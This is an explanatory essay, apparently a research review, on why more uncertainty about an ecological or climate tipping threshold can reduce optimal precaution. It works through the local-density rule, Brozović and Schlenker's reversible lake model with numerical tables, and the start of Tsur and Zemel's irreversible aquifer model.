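# Why greater uncertainty about a tipping threshold can reduce optimal precaution

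## How spreading beliefs about a threshold changes the reward for caution

A threshold, or tipping point, is the level of a controlled quantity beyond which a system switches to a worse state. Shallow lakes are the textbook example. Phosphorus and nitrogen wash in from farmland, and the lake stays clear for a long time, but past a certain load algae spread, oxygen falls and the water turns murky. *The Economics of Tipping Points*, a research review by Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), describes the trade-off between the value of a clear lake for fishing and recreation and the value of using the lake to dispose of agricultural wastewater. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) gives other examples. A fish stock dies out below a minimum population, resistant bacteria take over when doctors use an antibiotic too heavily, and enough debris in low earth orbit would set off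 a cascade of collisions.

In most of these cases nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. In several economic models, contrary to common sense, knowing less about its position does not always mean a manager should stay further back. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, found for a model lake that the best amount of caution can first rise and then fall as uncertainty grows. They later published this result in a journal as *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011).

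Suppose a regulator sets how much runoff the farms around a lake may release. If she knows that the present load is just below the threshold, a further cut gains her nothing, because the lake is already safe. If she is slightly unsure, the load may already be a little too high, and a modest cut could save the lake. If she has almost no idea where the threshold is, the same cut protects against only a small fraction of the threshold's possible positions, so it barely improves the lake's chances, while the farms lose as much as before.

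### The terms

Threshold uncertainty means that the decision-maker does not know where the threshold lies and represents its possible positions with a probability distribution. *A Class of Singular Control Problems* (2025) says that recent work usually assumes the exact value is unknown beforehand but follows a known probability law. That is a strong assumption. Many economists reserve the word "uncertainty" for cases in which even the probabilities are unknown, and call the other cases "risk". CORE Econ's textbook unit *Economic dynamics* makes this distinction and classes environmental tipping points as cases with unknown probabilities. Under these definitions, the models in this field are models of risk, and they are of little use to a manager who cannot put any distribution on the threshold.

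A random shock is variation in the system itself that the manager does not control, such as a wet spring that washes extra phosphorus into the lake. Research can reduce the manager's uncertainty about the threshold, but it can't reduce this variation. Brozović and Schlenker therefore use separate standard deviations for the natural inflow and for the manager's beliefs about the threshold.

Some shifts are permanent, but a threshold is reversible if the system can recross it and return to its better state. The return may take more than undoing the last step. The lake, for example, may clear only after the load has dropped well below the level at which the water turned murky, which Li and colleagues call hysteresis.

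Precaution is the difference between the best choice and the choice that would be best if there were no threshold. If the manager does best to let the farms release 45 units, but would do best to allow 80 if there were no threshold, her precaution is 35 units.

### Three things that go by the name of "more uncertainty"

Much of the disagreement about whether uncertainty calls for caution comes from people meaning different things by "more uncertainty". For example, a manager might believe that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 60 units.

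Her beliefs might widen to the range from 30 to 70. Thresholds below 40 and above 60 are now possible, but the mean is still 50. This is a mean-preserving spread, and "spread" on its own always means this kind of widening. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) used such spreads in an experiment reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They told groups of players that the threshold was exactly 150, or that it lay within 145–155, 140–160, 135–165 or 100–200, so only the width changed between versions of the game.

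Her beliefs might instead widen on one side only, to the range from 30 to 60. This also lowers the mean to 45, which is bad news about where the threshold lies. If she then holds back more, the added uncertainty may not be the reason.

A manager might also become more convinced that the lake has a threshold at all. If she raises the probability from 50 to 75 percent, without changing where she would expect to find the threshold, her overall chance of catastrophe rises by half. Brozović and Schlenker point out that the economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel, in one line of earlier work, use "more uncertainty" in roughly this sense, to mean a higher hazard rate, or a greater risk that the event occurs. Tsur and Zemel find that more uncertainty always increases caution when catastrophes carry a one-off penalty and can be repaired. Their result differs from the lake result partly because the two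 pairs of economists increased different things.

### The one-period problem

The simplest model has a single decision. A planner chooses a level of activity x, for instance the nutrient load that she allows. It yields a benefit B(x). If x reaches the threshold, she suffers a fixed loss L. Write F(x) for the probability that the threshold lies at or below x, which is the total crossing probability. She picks x to make the expected payoff

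B(x) − L F(x)

as large as possible.

Now let her consider one small step further, of size h. The step brings an extra benefit of B′(x)h, where B′ is the benefit of one more unit. It does harm only if the threshold happens to lie within that step. The probability of that is f(x)h, where f(x) is the local density, the probability per unit that the threshold sits just beyond the present operating point. The step therefore costs L f(x)h on average, and at a best choice inside the permitted range the two sides balance:

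B′(x) = L f(x).

The total crossing probability F(x) does not appear in this condition, although it matters a great deal for how worried the planner should be. F(x) is the sum of all the risk she has accepted up to x, and a small step back removes only the last part of it. The marginal benefit of caution therefore depends on the probability density at x.

If each unit of activity is worth the same amount g, the condition becomes f(x) = g/L, so the planner's break-even density is g/L. For example, if the loss from crossing the threshold equals the value of 50 units of activity, the break-even density is 0.02, or 2 percent per unit. The planner then gains from a small step back where the density is higher than this, and from a small step forward where it is lower.

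Barrett derives the same rule for countries choosing how far to cut emissions to avoid a climate catastrophe. The planner cuts until the marginal cost equals the ordinary benefit of slower warming plus the loss from catastrophe times the probability density of the threshold at the chosen cut. He warns that this condition is not sufficient for a maximum. The payoff can have two peaks with a valley between them, and the condition holds at both peaks and at the bottom of the valley. The planner therefore has to compare the peaks to find the best choice.

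The same logic applies outside environmental problems. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, studies people who each decide whether to contribute to a project, such as residents who petition City Hall for a traffic signal without knowing how many requests it takes. Here, reaching the threshold is the good outcome. One more contribution matters only if it brings the total to the threshold, and the probability of that is the density at the current total. A player contributes when this density exceeds c/v, the cost of contributing divided by the value of the project. McBride then widens the threshold's distribution without changing its mean, which raises the density far out in the tail and lowers it near the peak. Contributions go up if the project is worth enough that people contribute until the total is far out in the tail, and go down if it is worth so little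 that the total stops near the peak.

The rule also distinguishes the three kinds of "more uncertainty". Suppose a manager is at a load of 45 and first believes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 60. Her crossing probability is 25 percent and the local density is 0.05. If her beliefs spread symmetrically to 30–70, the crossing probability rises to 37.5 percent but the density halves to 0.025. If they spread only downward, to 30–60, the crossing probability rises to 50 percent and the density falls to 0.033. Both figures rise only for a manager who becomes more convinced that a threshold exists, from 12.5 to about 19 percent and from 0.025 to 0.0375. Her stronger conviction multiplies F by a constant, which has the same effect on the payoff as multiplying the loss L. A larger loss reduces the payoff from high choices at least as much as from low ones, so it can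 never make a higher choice best, whereas a wider spread of beliefs might.

### When the reward rises and when it falls

Whether a spread raises or lowers the local density depends on where the planner stands. Suppose her beliefs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s, and suppose she operates at a distance d below its mean. The local density is then

f = (1 / (s√(2π))) · exp(−d² / (2s²)).

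Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to s gives

−1/s + d²/s³ = (d² − s²)/s³.

More spread raises the density while s is below d and lowers it once s exceeds d.

Widening the bell curve has two effects on the probability density at the operating point. It moves probability outward from the middle, which raises the density at that point (the d²/s³ term), and it spreads the same total probability over a wider range, which lowers it (the −1/s term). The first effect dominates when beliefs are tight and the operating point lies well outside the bulk of the curve, and the second dominates when beliefs are so wide that the operating point lies inside it.

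For a planner who operates 10 units below the mean the numbers are as follows.

| Standard deviation s | Local density (per unit) | Total crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000007 | about 0% |
| 5 | 0.011 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.024 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.018 | 31% |
| 40 | 0.010 | 40% |

The crossing probability rises with s throughout the table, towards a limit of 50 percent. The density peaks at s = 10 and has fallen by more than half by s = 40. With a break-even density of 0.02, a planner at this point gains from a small step back only if s is between about 7 and 17. At s = 40 she faces a 40 percent chance of disaster, but a small step back is still not worthwhile.

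Even for a large step back, the reward for caution eventually falls as uncertainty grows, because a retreat of fixed size covers a shrinking share of a widening distribution. Stepping back by 10 units lowers the crossing probability by about 2 percentage points when the standard deviation s is 5, by 14 points when s is 10, by 15 points when s is 20 and by 9 points when s is 40. The reduction peaks when s is about 15, a higher value than for a small step.

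### From holding back to giving up

The planner's activity is fixed in the table, but a planner who optimises will adjust it as her beliefs widen. An example that can be solved by hand shows how. Each unit of activity is worth 2, crossing the threshold reduces her payoff by 100, and activity cannot exceed 80. She believes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 − w and 50 + w, so a larger w widens the range without changing the mean.

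She runs no risk up to 50 − w, so she will go at least that far. Inside the range, the threshold's probability density is 1/(2w), so each further unit brings in 2 but costs 100/(2w) = 50/w on average. If w is below 25, each of these units loses money on average. Her best choice is therefore either to stop at the safe edge, 50 − w, or to ignore the threshold and go to 80.

| Half-width w | Payoff at the safe edge | Payoff at 80 | Best choice | Precaution |
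|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | 45 | 35 |
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 15 | 70 | 60 | 35 | 45 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 30 or 80 | 50 or 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 72.5 | 80 | 0 |

Up to w = 20, the planner responds as one would intuitively expect, giving up one more unit of activity for each unit increase in w. Just past that point, her precaution drops from 50 units to zero, and she goes from no risk to certain catastrophe, because the highest possible threshold, 50 + w, stays below her unrestricted activity level of 80 until w reaches 30. She accepts the loss of 100 because avoiding it for sure would now mean forgoing more than 50 units of activity worth 2 each, and so giving up more than 100.

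Between w = 20 and w = 25, the local-density rule does not give the best choice. The density is still above 0.02, so a planner at the safe edge who considers one step at a time would find that each step's expected loss exceeds its gain, and would stay put. Yet going all the way to 80 is worthwhile, because every unit beyond 50 + w adds benefit with no further risk. Barrett warned about this kind of two-peaked payoff. Above w = 25, the density is low enough that even the first step into the range is worthwhile.

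The width at which the planner stops retreating to the safe edge depends on the loss-to-gain ratio, which is 50 in the example. If the loss is 150, the ratio is 75 and she keeps retreating until w = 37.5. If the loss is 200, she keeps retreating at every width up to 50, where the safe edge reaches zero, so the common-sense rule is right over the whole range. The reversal therefore applies to losses that are moderate relative to the gains forgone through caution, and anyone applying it has to say whether the loss in their case is moderate in this sense.

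The sudden jump owes something to the uniform distribution, which has a hard safe edge. Normal beliefs with mean 50 have none, and under them precaution can also decline gradually. With the same gain and loss, the rule f = g/L puts the best cautious choice at a distance below the mean of

d = s · √(2 ln(50 / (s√(2π)))).

That is 4.3 units at s = 2, 8.3 at s = 5 and 12.1 at s = 12, before shrinking to 9.6 at s = 17. If the ceiling on activity is 70, the planner follows this curve up and part of the way down, then gives up a little beyond s = 17. If the ceiling is 80, giving up is more attractive, and she does so at about s = 12, near the top of the curve.

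In Barrett's climate model, a wider range of possible thresholds makes complete safety more expensive, but it can also make reducing the risk worthwhile at smaller losses. In his numerical case, twenty countries avoid catastrophe only if their combined emissions cuts reach a threshold, which is 600 units on average. If the threshold is exactly 600, avoiding catastrophe is worthwhile for the group when it would cost each country at least 50. If the threshold is spread evenly over 550–650, the loss that justifies complete safety rises to 78, and over 450–750 it rises to 153, because complete safety requires cutting to the top of the range. But the smallest loss that justifies some reduction in risk falls from 100 to 75 when the range widens from 500–700 to 450–750. Each unit of abatement reduces the risk by less, but the range begins closer to what countries would do anyway, so reaching it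 costs less. Barrett also finds that the best joint effort may be much higher with an uncertain threshold than if warming were only gradual.

A group can also give up on avoiding the threshold because of its members' individual incentives. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, full avoidance is best for the group at every width they use, but self-interested players can sustain it only while the range is less than 15.8 units wide. When the range is narrow, a player who withholds a contribution raises her own risk enough to deter her, but this effect shrinks as the range widens, until withholding barely changes her risk. The local probability density falls just as it does for a single planner, but cooperation fails at a much smaller width than would make avoidance a bad choice for the group.

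### A cliff that becomes a slope

The economist David Pannell applies the same reasoning to environmental management in *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, a 2012 post on his blog, Pannell Discussions. In his example, a variable that a manager monitors stands at 0.49 and is about to rise to 0.51. If the threshold is known to be 0.5, preventing the rise removes 100 percent of the risk. If 0.5 is only the best guess and the uncertainty is large, preventing the rise lowers the probability of a bad outcome by just 4 percent. Even if ecologists are right that the threshold is a cliff edge, a manager who does not know where it is faces what Pannell calls "more of a hill slope", and may reasonably choose more measured action.

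The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends largely on the starting point. A drop of 4 percentage points over a distance of 0.02 means a density of 2 per unit, which for a bell curve corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2. Pannell's manager starts almost at the mean of her beliefs, where d is zero and any spread lowers the density. If she started at 0.3 instead, uncertainty would give her a reason to act. A cut of 0.02 would gain her nothing if she knew the threshold was 0.5, but it would lower the risk by about 2.4 percentage points if her beliefs were centred there with a standard deviation of 0.2.

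In another objection to the post, Thomas Brinsmead compared the manager to someone picking berries near a cliff in fog. A step closer yields a few more berries, but a fall means death, so a sensible picker keeps well away. Pannell replied that giving bad outcomes extra weight, as a risk-averse person would, raised the best intensity of management in his example only from 0.75 to 0.8. Brinsmead answered that the costs and benefits in that example were of similar size, with a ratio of about 1.5, and that a ratio of 10 or more would change the result considerably. Pannell agreed that a greater loss calls for staying further back, but doubted that such high ratios are common, since large environmental projects tend to cost more than people expect. They differed mainly over the loss-to-gain ratio, which also separates the planner who gives up at w = 20 from the one who never does. Wide uncertainty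 can also make it more valuable to locate the threshold, even where it weakens the case for caution. In Brinsmead's example, a picker who narrows the uncertainty about the cliff edge from a kilometre to a hundred metres gains 900 metres of berries.

### What a single period leaves out

In a one-period model, the planner chooses once and the outcome follows immediately. Barrett describes his as compressing perhaps a century of decisions into one. Time matters because pollution and carbon accumulate, so today's choice changes where tomorrow's manager starts. The gains from activity also arrive early, while the damage may come late.

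This account also leaves out learning. If a lake has stayed clear at a load of 45, its threshold must be higher, barring delay, and the manager should shift all the probability placed below 45 to higher loads. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) includes this kind of good news from survival among the effects that shape the best policy over time, along with an irreversibility effect that is present even when the tipping point is known. The next step then depends on the threshold hazard, which is the local density divided by the probability that the threshold has not yet been passed. Florian Diekert notes in his work on shared resources with an unknown threshold that trying a higher level reveals only whether that level is safe.

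The loss L is a fixed sum, so it doesn't show whether the lake can recover. If it can, L covers only the murky years and the expense of cleaning up, and is small. If it can't, L includes everything the lake would ever have provided, and the loss-to-gain ratio may be large enough to rule out giving up. The one-period problem also leaves out the possibility that the manager has already crossed a reversible threshold, in which case cutting the load is worthwhile because it might bring the clear water back.

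## Brozović and Schlenker's model of a lake with a reversible threshold

Brozović and Schlenker study a lake in which phosphorus carries over from one period to the next and clear water can return after a bad year. Their model has an exact solution, whereas economists studying similar lakes had previously relied mostly on numerical approximation. The solution makes it possible to calculate how a lake manager's best choice changes as she becomes less certain about the threshold.

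### The lake

Write X for the phosphorus in the lake at the start of a period. A share B of it is still there one period later. Nature adds b on average, the farms add an amount l that the manager sets, and a random shock v adds or removes a little more. Brozović and Schlenker call the total before the shock the combined loading:

c = BX + b + l.

Two equations of motion then give next period's stock, depending on whether c + v reaches the threshold θ:

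next stock = c + v + u₁  if c + v is below θ,

next stock = c + v + r + u₂  if c + v is at or above θ.

The extra amount r is phosphorus that the lake recycles into the water once it has turned murky. The terms u₁ and u₂ are further shocks that arrive too late to affect whether the lake crosses the threshold.

In each period society receives kl − X². Farms gain k from each unit of runoff l, and the damage from phosphorus is the square of the stock X, so an extra unit does more damage in a dirty lake than in a clean one. The manager maximises the sum of these payoffs over all future periods, with each period counting δ times as much as the one before.

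The threshold is reversible, with no hysteresis. Whether the lake is murky depends only on whether this period's total phosphorus reaches θ. Last period's state matters only through the phosphorus left over.

### Why the problem has an exact solution

Suppose the lake starts a period with one more unit of phosphorus than usual. B units of it will carry over, so the manager can cut the farms' load by B units and arrive at the same combined loading as before. From then on everything proceeds as it would have done anyway. The best combined loading therefore does not depend on how dirty the lake is today, and the extra unit costs her exactly two things, the runoff she gives up (worth Bk) and the damage it does this period. The value of having a lake with stock X is then

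V(X) = α − BkX − X²,

where α is a constant. With this in hand the manager's endless problem shrinks to the choice of a single number, c.

Because of the shock v, one more gram of phosphorus makes a crossing only slightly more likely, so the choice can be analyzed with calculus. Without the shock, one more gram at the edge of a known threshold would add the whole of r to the lake, and calculus would not work there. A commenter on Pannell Discussions described the same approach in a study of the Goulburn Broken catchment in Australia, where every action had a small effect on the cumulative probability that the system would flip within the time horizon. He wrote that this made marginal analysis usable again.

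### Reading the formula

If there were no threshold, the manager would aim for the stock at which one more unit of runoff is worth exactly what it costs. The unit brings in k now. Next period it costs 2X in extra damage and Bk in runoff forgone. Setting k = δ(Bk + 2X) gives what Brozović and Schlenker call the target stock:

target = (k/2)(1/δ − B).

Brozović and Schlenker take most of their numbers from Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems*: k = 1.5, δ = 0.99, B = 0.1, b = 0.02, r = 0.2 and a shock variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of 0.14). With these values, the target is 0.683.

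With a threshold, the best combined loading satisfies

c = target − r·F(c) − ½·f(c)·L.

F(c) is the probability of crossing the threshold and f(c) is the local density, both of which now take the shock into account. If the threshold θ is known and the shock has standard deviation σ, then F(c) = 1 − Φ((θ − c)/σ) and f(c) = φ((θ − c)/σ)/σ, where Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

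L is the loss from crossing, and it has three parts:

L = Bkr + 2θr + r².

Bkr is the runoff the farms must give up next period to offset what remains of the recycled phosphorus. The other two parts are the extra damage from a stock of θ + r instead of θ. If r is random, L also includes its variance, and the manager restricts runoff further. For a threshold at 0.983, which is 0.3 above the target, L is 0.03 + 0.393 + 0.04, or about 0.46. A lake held at the target without shocks yields about 0.43 per period, so a crossing costs roughly one period's income.

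The term r·F(c) accounts for the phosphorus that the manager expects the lake to recycle. She lets the farms release less because the lake itself may supply some of the phosphorus she is willing to allow. The term would be present even if she could not affect whether the lake crosses the threshold.

The other deduction, ½·f(c)·L, is her effort to avoid a crossing. It is how far next period's expected stock lies below the target, which is what Brozović and Schlenker mean by a precautionary reduction. It follows from the local-density rule, except that the marginal benefit of activity is no longer constant. The marginal benefit is now twice the distance between the expected stock and the target, so she gives up more benefit with each further unit she holds back, and the factor of two leads to the ½ in the formula.

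Because f and L are positive for any threshold above zero, precaution in this sense is never negative. In *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011) similarly find that a possible shift in the dynamics of a harvested resource makes the best management more cautious whenever management affects the chance of the shift. Both results compare a world with a threshold to one without, so they don't imply that a manager who already believes in the threshold should take more precaution as her knowledge of it gets worse.

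The formula also covers a manager who stops trying to keep the stock below the threshold. Suppose there are almost no shocks and she knows where the threshold is. If she stays beyond it permanently, recycled phosphorus takes the place of r units of runoff in every period, which costs kr = 0.3. Holding the stock a distance D below the target costs δD². She therefore keeps the stock just under the threshold if D is below about 0.55, which corresponds to a threshold between 0.13 and 0.683. If the threshold is lower, she lets the lake go murky and cuts runoff only enough to bring the stock back to the target.

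### Larger shocks

Brozović and Schlenker first assume the threshold is known and increase the variance of the shock. They prove that, whatever the other parameters, there is some threshold at which a larger variance lowers the optimal loading (Proposition 6). For any fixed threshold, the optimal loading rises again once the variance is large (Proposition 7). As the variance grows further, the loading approaches the target minus r/2, because the lake then crosses the threshold about half the time whatever the manager does (Proposition 5).

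With the threshold at 0.983, solving their formula gives precaution of 0.037 when shocks have a standard deviation of 0.14. Precaution rises to 0.112 at a standard deviation of 0.3, reaches about 0.12 between 0.4 and 0.5, and falls to 0.084 at 1.0. It rises at first because larger shocks let a bad year push the lake over the threshold even from a comfortable margin. It later falls because the shocks are so large that the weather almost entirely determines whether the lake crosses the threshold. Cutting runoff then costs the farms just as much but barely changes the odds.

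Large shocks also sometimes help the lake. A very dry year may leave so little phosphorus in the water that a murky lake clears. Brozović and Schlenker cite this in explaining why their result differs from that of Tsur and Zemel, whose model imposes one-off penalties that no lucky shock can undo.

The shocks u₁ and u₂ don't affect the manager's choice if they have the same variance, because in the next period she offsets any effect they still have on the stock. She responds only to variation that can push the lake over the threshold.

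### Wider beliefs about the threshold

If the shock keeps its standard deviation of 0.14 but the manager is unsure where the threshold is, she averages the two deductions in the formula over all the positions she thinks possible. Brozović and Schlenker use this to explain why uncertainty about the threshold can either raise or lower the loading she chooses. With a shock standard deviation of 0.2, the optimal loading for a known threshold is lowest when the threshold is near 0.4. If a manager who was certain of that position becomes less certain, she shifts weight to positions where caution is less useful, so she allows more loading. If she had instead been certain that the threshold was at 1.4, where caution is almost pointless, becoming less certain would shift weight to positions where it is useful, and she would allow less.

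The lake crosses when c + v reaches θ, so the crossing probability depends only on the difference between c + v and θ. If her beliefs follow a normal distribution, both are normal and their variances add. A shock variance of 0.02 and a belief variance of 0.09 give a total of 0.11. The table applies this to a threshold whose mean is 0.983, again 0.3 above the target. The working paper contains the formula but not these figures.

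| Standard deviation of beliefs | Crossing probability | Best combined loading | Precaution (expected stock below target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.644 | 0.037 |
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.638 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.623 | 0.056 |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 0.591 | 0.081 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 0.570 | 0.091 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.561 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.557 | 0.084 |
| 1.0 | 34% | 0.561 | 0.054 |

Consistent with Proposition 9, precaution more than doubles as the standard deviation of beliefs about the threshold rises from zero to about 0.33, and then declines. The first small increase in uncertainty has little effect because random weather already contributes a standard deviation of 0.14, so another 0.05 adds little to the total variance.

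Proposition 10 states that as beliefs about the threshold widen without limit, the effect of further widening on the loading approaches zero. Precaution therefore declines slowly. Uncertainty makes it very small only when the standard deviation reaches about 2, three times the target stock, where precaution is 0.029.

Uncertainty about the threshold and weather shocks are not fully interchangeable, even though their variances add. With a total standard deviation of 0.42, precaution is 0.090 if nearly all of it comes from beliefs about the threshold, as in the row for 0.4, but 0.124 if the threshold is known and all of it comes from the shock. The two differ because the damage from crossing depends on the lake's stock of phosphorus. With a known threshold of 0.983, any crossing leaves a stock of at least 0.983 plus the recycled phosphorus. With an uncertain threshold, a crossing is more likely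 when the threshold is low, and the stock and the damage are then smaller.

### Two measures that part company

In the last two columns of the table, precaution peaks at a standard deviation of about 0.33, while the loading keeps falling until about 0.6. As the standard deviation rises between those points, the manager tightens the limit on runoff even though precaution, as Brozović and Schlenker measure it, falls.

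Proposition 8 of the working paper rules this out, stating that a wider spread of beliefs increases the precautionary reduction if and only if it lowers the best loading. But the proof seems to leave out a term. When Brozović and Schlenker differentiate the expected stock with respect to the spread, they count only the effect through the loading. A wider spread also changes the probability of crossing the threshold at a given loading. For a manager who operates below the mean of her beliefs, it raises that probability and therefore the amount of recycled phosphorus she should expect. She lowers the farms' limit partly to make room for this phosphorus.

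Their discussion of larger shocks has the same gap. To prove Proposition 6, they choose the threshold position that puts the best loading exactly one shock standard deviation below the threshold. At that distance, a small increase in the standard deviation leaves the local density unchanged. The loading therefore falls only because the manager expects more recycling, and precaution, as they define it, falls slightly. Their claim that larger shocks can increase precaution still holds for thresholds further away, as the rise from 0.037 to 0.112 shows.

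How much precaution falls as uncertainty grows depends on how precaution is measured. If it means the manager's choice itself, as in the one-period problem, the measure is the target minus the loading. This gap grows from 0.039 for a known threshold to about 0.126, then shrinks only to 0.1, however wide the beliefs about the threshold become. Farms are therefore permitted a smaller load under total ignorance than under full knowledge. The sharp decline appears only in the part of the cut meant to keep the lake clear. That part is the right measure for studying whether to try to avoid the threshold, but the farms face the whole cut.

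### When the threshold probably lies below the target

Brozović and Schlenker draw a contour map of precaution. The horizontal axis shows expected resilience (the mean position of the threshold minus the target stock) from −0.5 to 0.5, and the vertical axis shows the standard deviation of the manager's beliefs. A small increase in uncertainty raises precaution in the shaded area and lowers it in the unshaded area. They report that other parameter values give similar maps.

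In the right half, the manager expects the target to be on the safe side of the threshold. The worked example above corresponds to a vertical line through this half, at 0.3.

On the left-hand half, the stock she would like is probably too high for clear water. Brozović and Schlenker describe this as a lake whose undesirable state is the resilient one. The purpose of a cut there is to restore clear water. If the mean threshold is 0.3 below the target, the formula gives precaution of 0.29 when she knows the threshold exactly, far more than any value in the table. Precaution then falls with each increase in the standard deviation, to 0.18 at 0.2, 0.10 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 1.0. There is no initial rise here because she starts close to the mean of her beliefs.

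Precaution also rises at first with uncertainty when the expected threshold is further below the target. If the threshold is known to be 0.5 below the target, restoring the lake requires such a deep cut in runoff that the manager barely tries, and precaution is 0.03. It rises to 0.11 at a standard deviation of 0.2, because the threshold may be within reach, then falls to 0.08 at a standard deviation of 0.5. So uncertainty can give a manager a reason to cut runoff whether she had given up on the lake or thought it was safe.

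### Optimists and pessimists

Brozović and Schlenker use the map to interpret a familiar dispute about climate policy. Pessimists want to cut emissions immediately until science has reduced the uncertainty, while optimists want no costly cuts until then. Both positions can follow from the same objectives, model and expected resilience if the camps differ only in how precisely they think they know the threshold. Brozović and Schlenker make the same point about pollution regulators in general in the abstract of their 2011 article.

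In their example, pessimists and optimists both expect a resilience of 0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the pessimists and 0.1 for the optimists. Reducing uncertainty then increases optimal precaution for the pessimists and decreases it for the optimists. This matches the formula, in which precaution at this expected resilience peaks at a standard deviation of about 0.25.

But the labels fit the slogans badly. Someone who wants cuts until more is known expects to relax them later, like the manager with a standard deviation of 0.1. Someone who wants to know more before cutting expects to do more later, like the manager with a standard deviation of 0.4. Swapping the labels would fix this. A bigger problem is that the two camps would take almost the same precaution now, 0.095 at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.102 at 0.4. In this illustration they disagree about what better science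 would imply, whereas the public dispute is mostly about whether to act at all.

The comparison also keeps the mean unchanged. Both camps would learn from actual research where the threshold is, or at least revise their best guess, and finding that it is lower than expected could easily outweigh the effect of reduced uncertainty. The illustration is better at explaining why two managers with equally pessimistic best guesses might interpret the same research programme differently.

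### A manager who never learns

The manager in the model never updates her beliefs, even though the stock she observes each period contains some evidence about which side of the threshold the lake was on. This matters most when she is very uncertain about the threshold. A normal distribution has no lower limit, and as it spreads, the share of it below any loading she might choose approaches half. At a standard deviation of 1.0, she sees a 34 percent chance of crossing the threshold at her best loading and a 16 percent chance that the threshold is below zero, which would mean the lake is murky even without phosphorus. Those beliefs make no sense if the lake has been clear for years.

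Suppose the lake has stayed clear at a total of 0.6, so the manager rules out every lower threshold. If the standard deviation was again 1.0 before she ruled these out, and she learns nothing further, her probability of crossing the threshold drops to about 4 percent and her best loading rises from 0.56 to about 0.62. As the original standard deviation grows without limit, her best loading returns to the target instead of stopping 0.1 short of it. She thus no longer makes the allowance for recycled phosphorus that had kept the limit on runoff tight.

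Precaution still falls with the corrected beliefs, from about 0.08 at a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 0.06 at 1.0, compared with a fall from 0.09 to 0.05 in the table. So the decline does not depend on the odd belief that the lake may have been past the threshold all along, although that belief exaggerates it.

Active learning gives a manager a further reason to approach the threshold. Rogers (2013), in *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, extends this line of work to a manager who revises her beliefs over time and knows in advance that she will. In his simulations of a shallow lake, she generally accepts a greater risk of crossing the threshold because knowing its location will be useful later. He reports this result for every prior distribution and every type of ecosystem dynamics he considered. He also notes that this knowledge has little or no value after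 an irreversible crossing.

### How much rests on an easy recovery

In the worked example, crossing the threshold is a mild event. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the stock jumps to 1.18 if the lake crosses at the mean threshold. The lake has one bad season, then returns to its old course after the farms cut runoff by 12 percent for one period, from the usual 0.49 to about 0.43.

The exact solution depends on recovery being this quick, because the value function assumes that the manager can offset any stock, however high, in a single period. Brozović and Schlenker allow this by putting no bounds on the farms' load, which can even be negative. This is harmless when B = 0.1, because nine tenths of the phosphorus disappears each period anyway. The assumption matters more in a lake that retains most of its phosphorus. If B were 0.9, the target would be only 0.083. A crossing would then leave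 a stock of 0.283, of which 0.255 would remain one period later, and the farms would have to remove about 0.19 units from the lake to return to the target. If they could not, a crossing would cause several periods of damage, and the exact solution would no longer apply.

Multiplying the loss L by ten, with everything else unchanged, roughly represents a longer recovery. Precaution then rises from 0.15 at a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.30 at 0.3, peaks at about 0.36 near 0.6, and falls to 0.32 at 1.0. It still declines, but the decline starts at almost twice the standard deviation it did with the original loss and reverses far less of the earlier rise. Diekert, citing the 2011 article, says its result depends on this same balance between the cost of control and the gain from reducing the risk.

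Hysteresis would raise the loss further. Rogers treats the shallow lake as hysteretic, so the textbook lake may not be a good example of the model that Brozović and Schlenker built for it. They expect that a manager facing an irreversible or hysteretic threshold would "presumably have an even larger incentive" to stay away from it, but they do not solve that case. They also suggest that precaution may rise or fall with uncertainty in a broad class of models, including irreversible ones, based on their rereading of other researchers' lake simulations.

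The possibility of recovery does not by itself determine whether a threshold should make the manager of a harvested resource more or less cautious. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) describes a small literature on the subject. In Reed's 1988 model, the ecosystem recovers at random, so policy cannot speed its recovery. Kvamsdal (2022) allows several regimes and finds that the threat of a shift can make the best harvest either more conservative or more aggressive.

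## Irreversible thresholds that are located by trial

A coastal aquifer may not recover, unlike Brozović and Schlenker's lake, which clears again after a bad season. Fresh groundwater keeps the sea out, but if pumping lowers the water table too far, salt water enters and can make the wells permanently unusable. The manager doesn't know where that limit is, and if she finds it by pumping more, she learns it too late to avoid crossing it.

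Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, analysed this problem for an aquifer refilled by natural recharge. The water table stays level if the planner pumps only as much as flows in, and falls if she pumps more. Once it falls past an unknown critical level, she can never pump again. They treated the trigger level of atmospheric pollution similarly in *Accounting for global warming risks*.

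In the aquifer model, the event happens the moment the water table falls below the critical level. Any depth the planner has already reached is therefore safe, and she takes a risk only when she lowers the table further than before. Tsur and Zemel prove that at least one optimal plan moves the table in only one direction, so she need not test a depth, retreat and test again.

### Where the planner stops

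Write x for the depth to which she has lowered the table, g for the net value of lowering it by one more metre, and D for the value of everything she loses if the event occurs. The threshold hazard is

λ(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

She keeps going while one more metre is worth more than the loss it risks, and stops where

g = λ(x) D.

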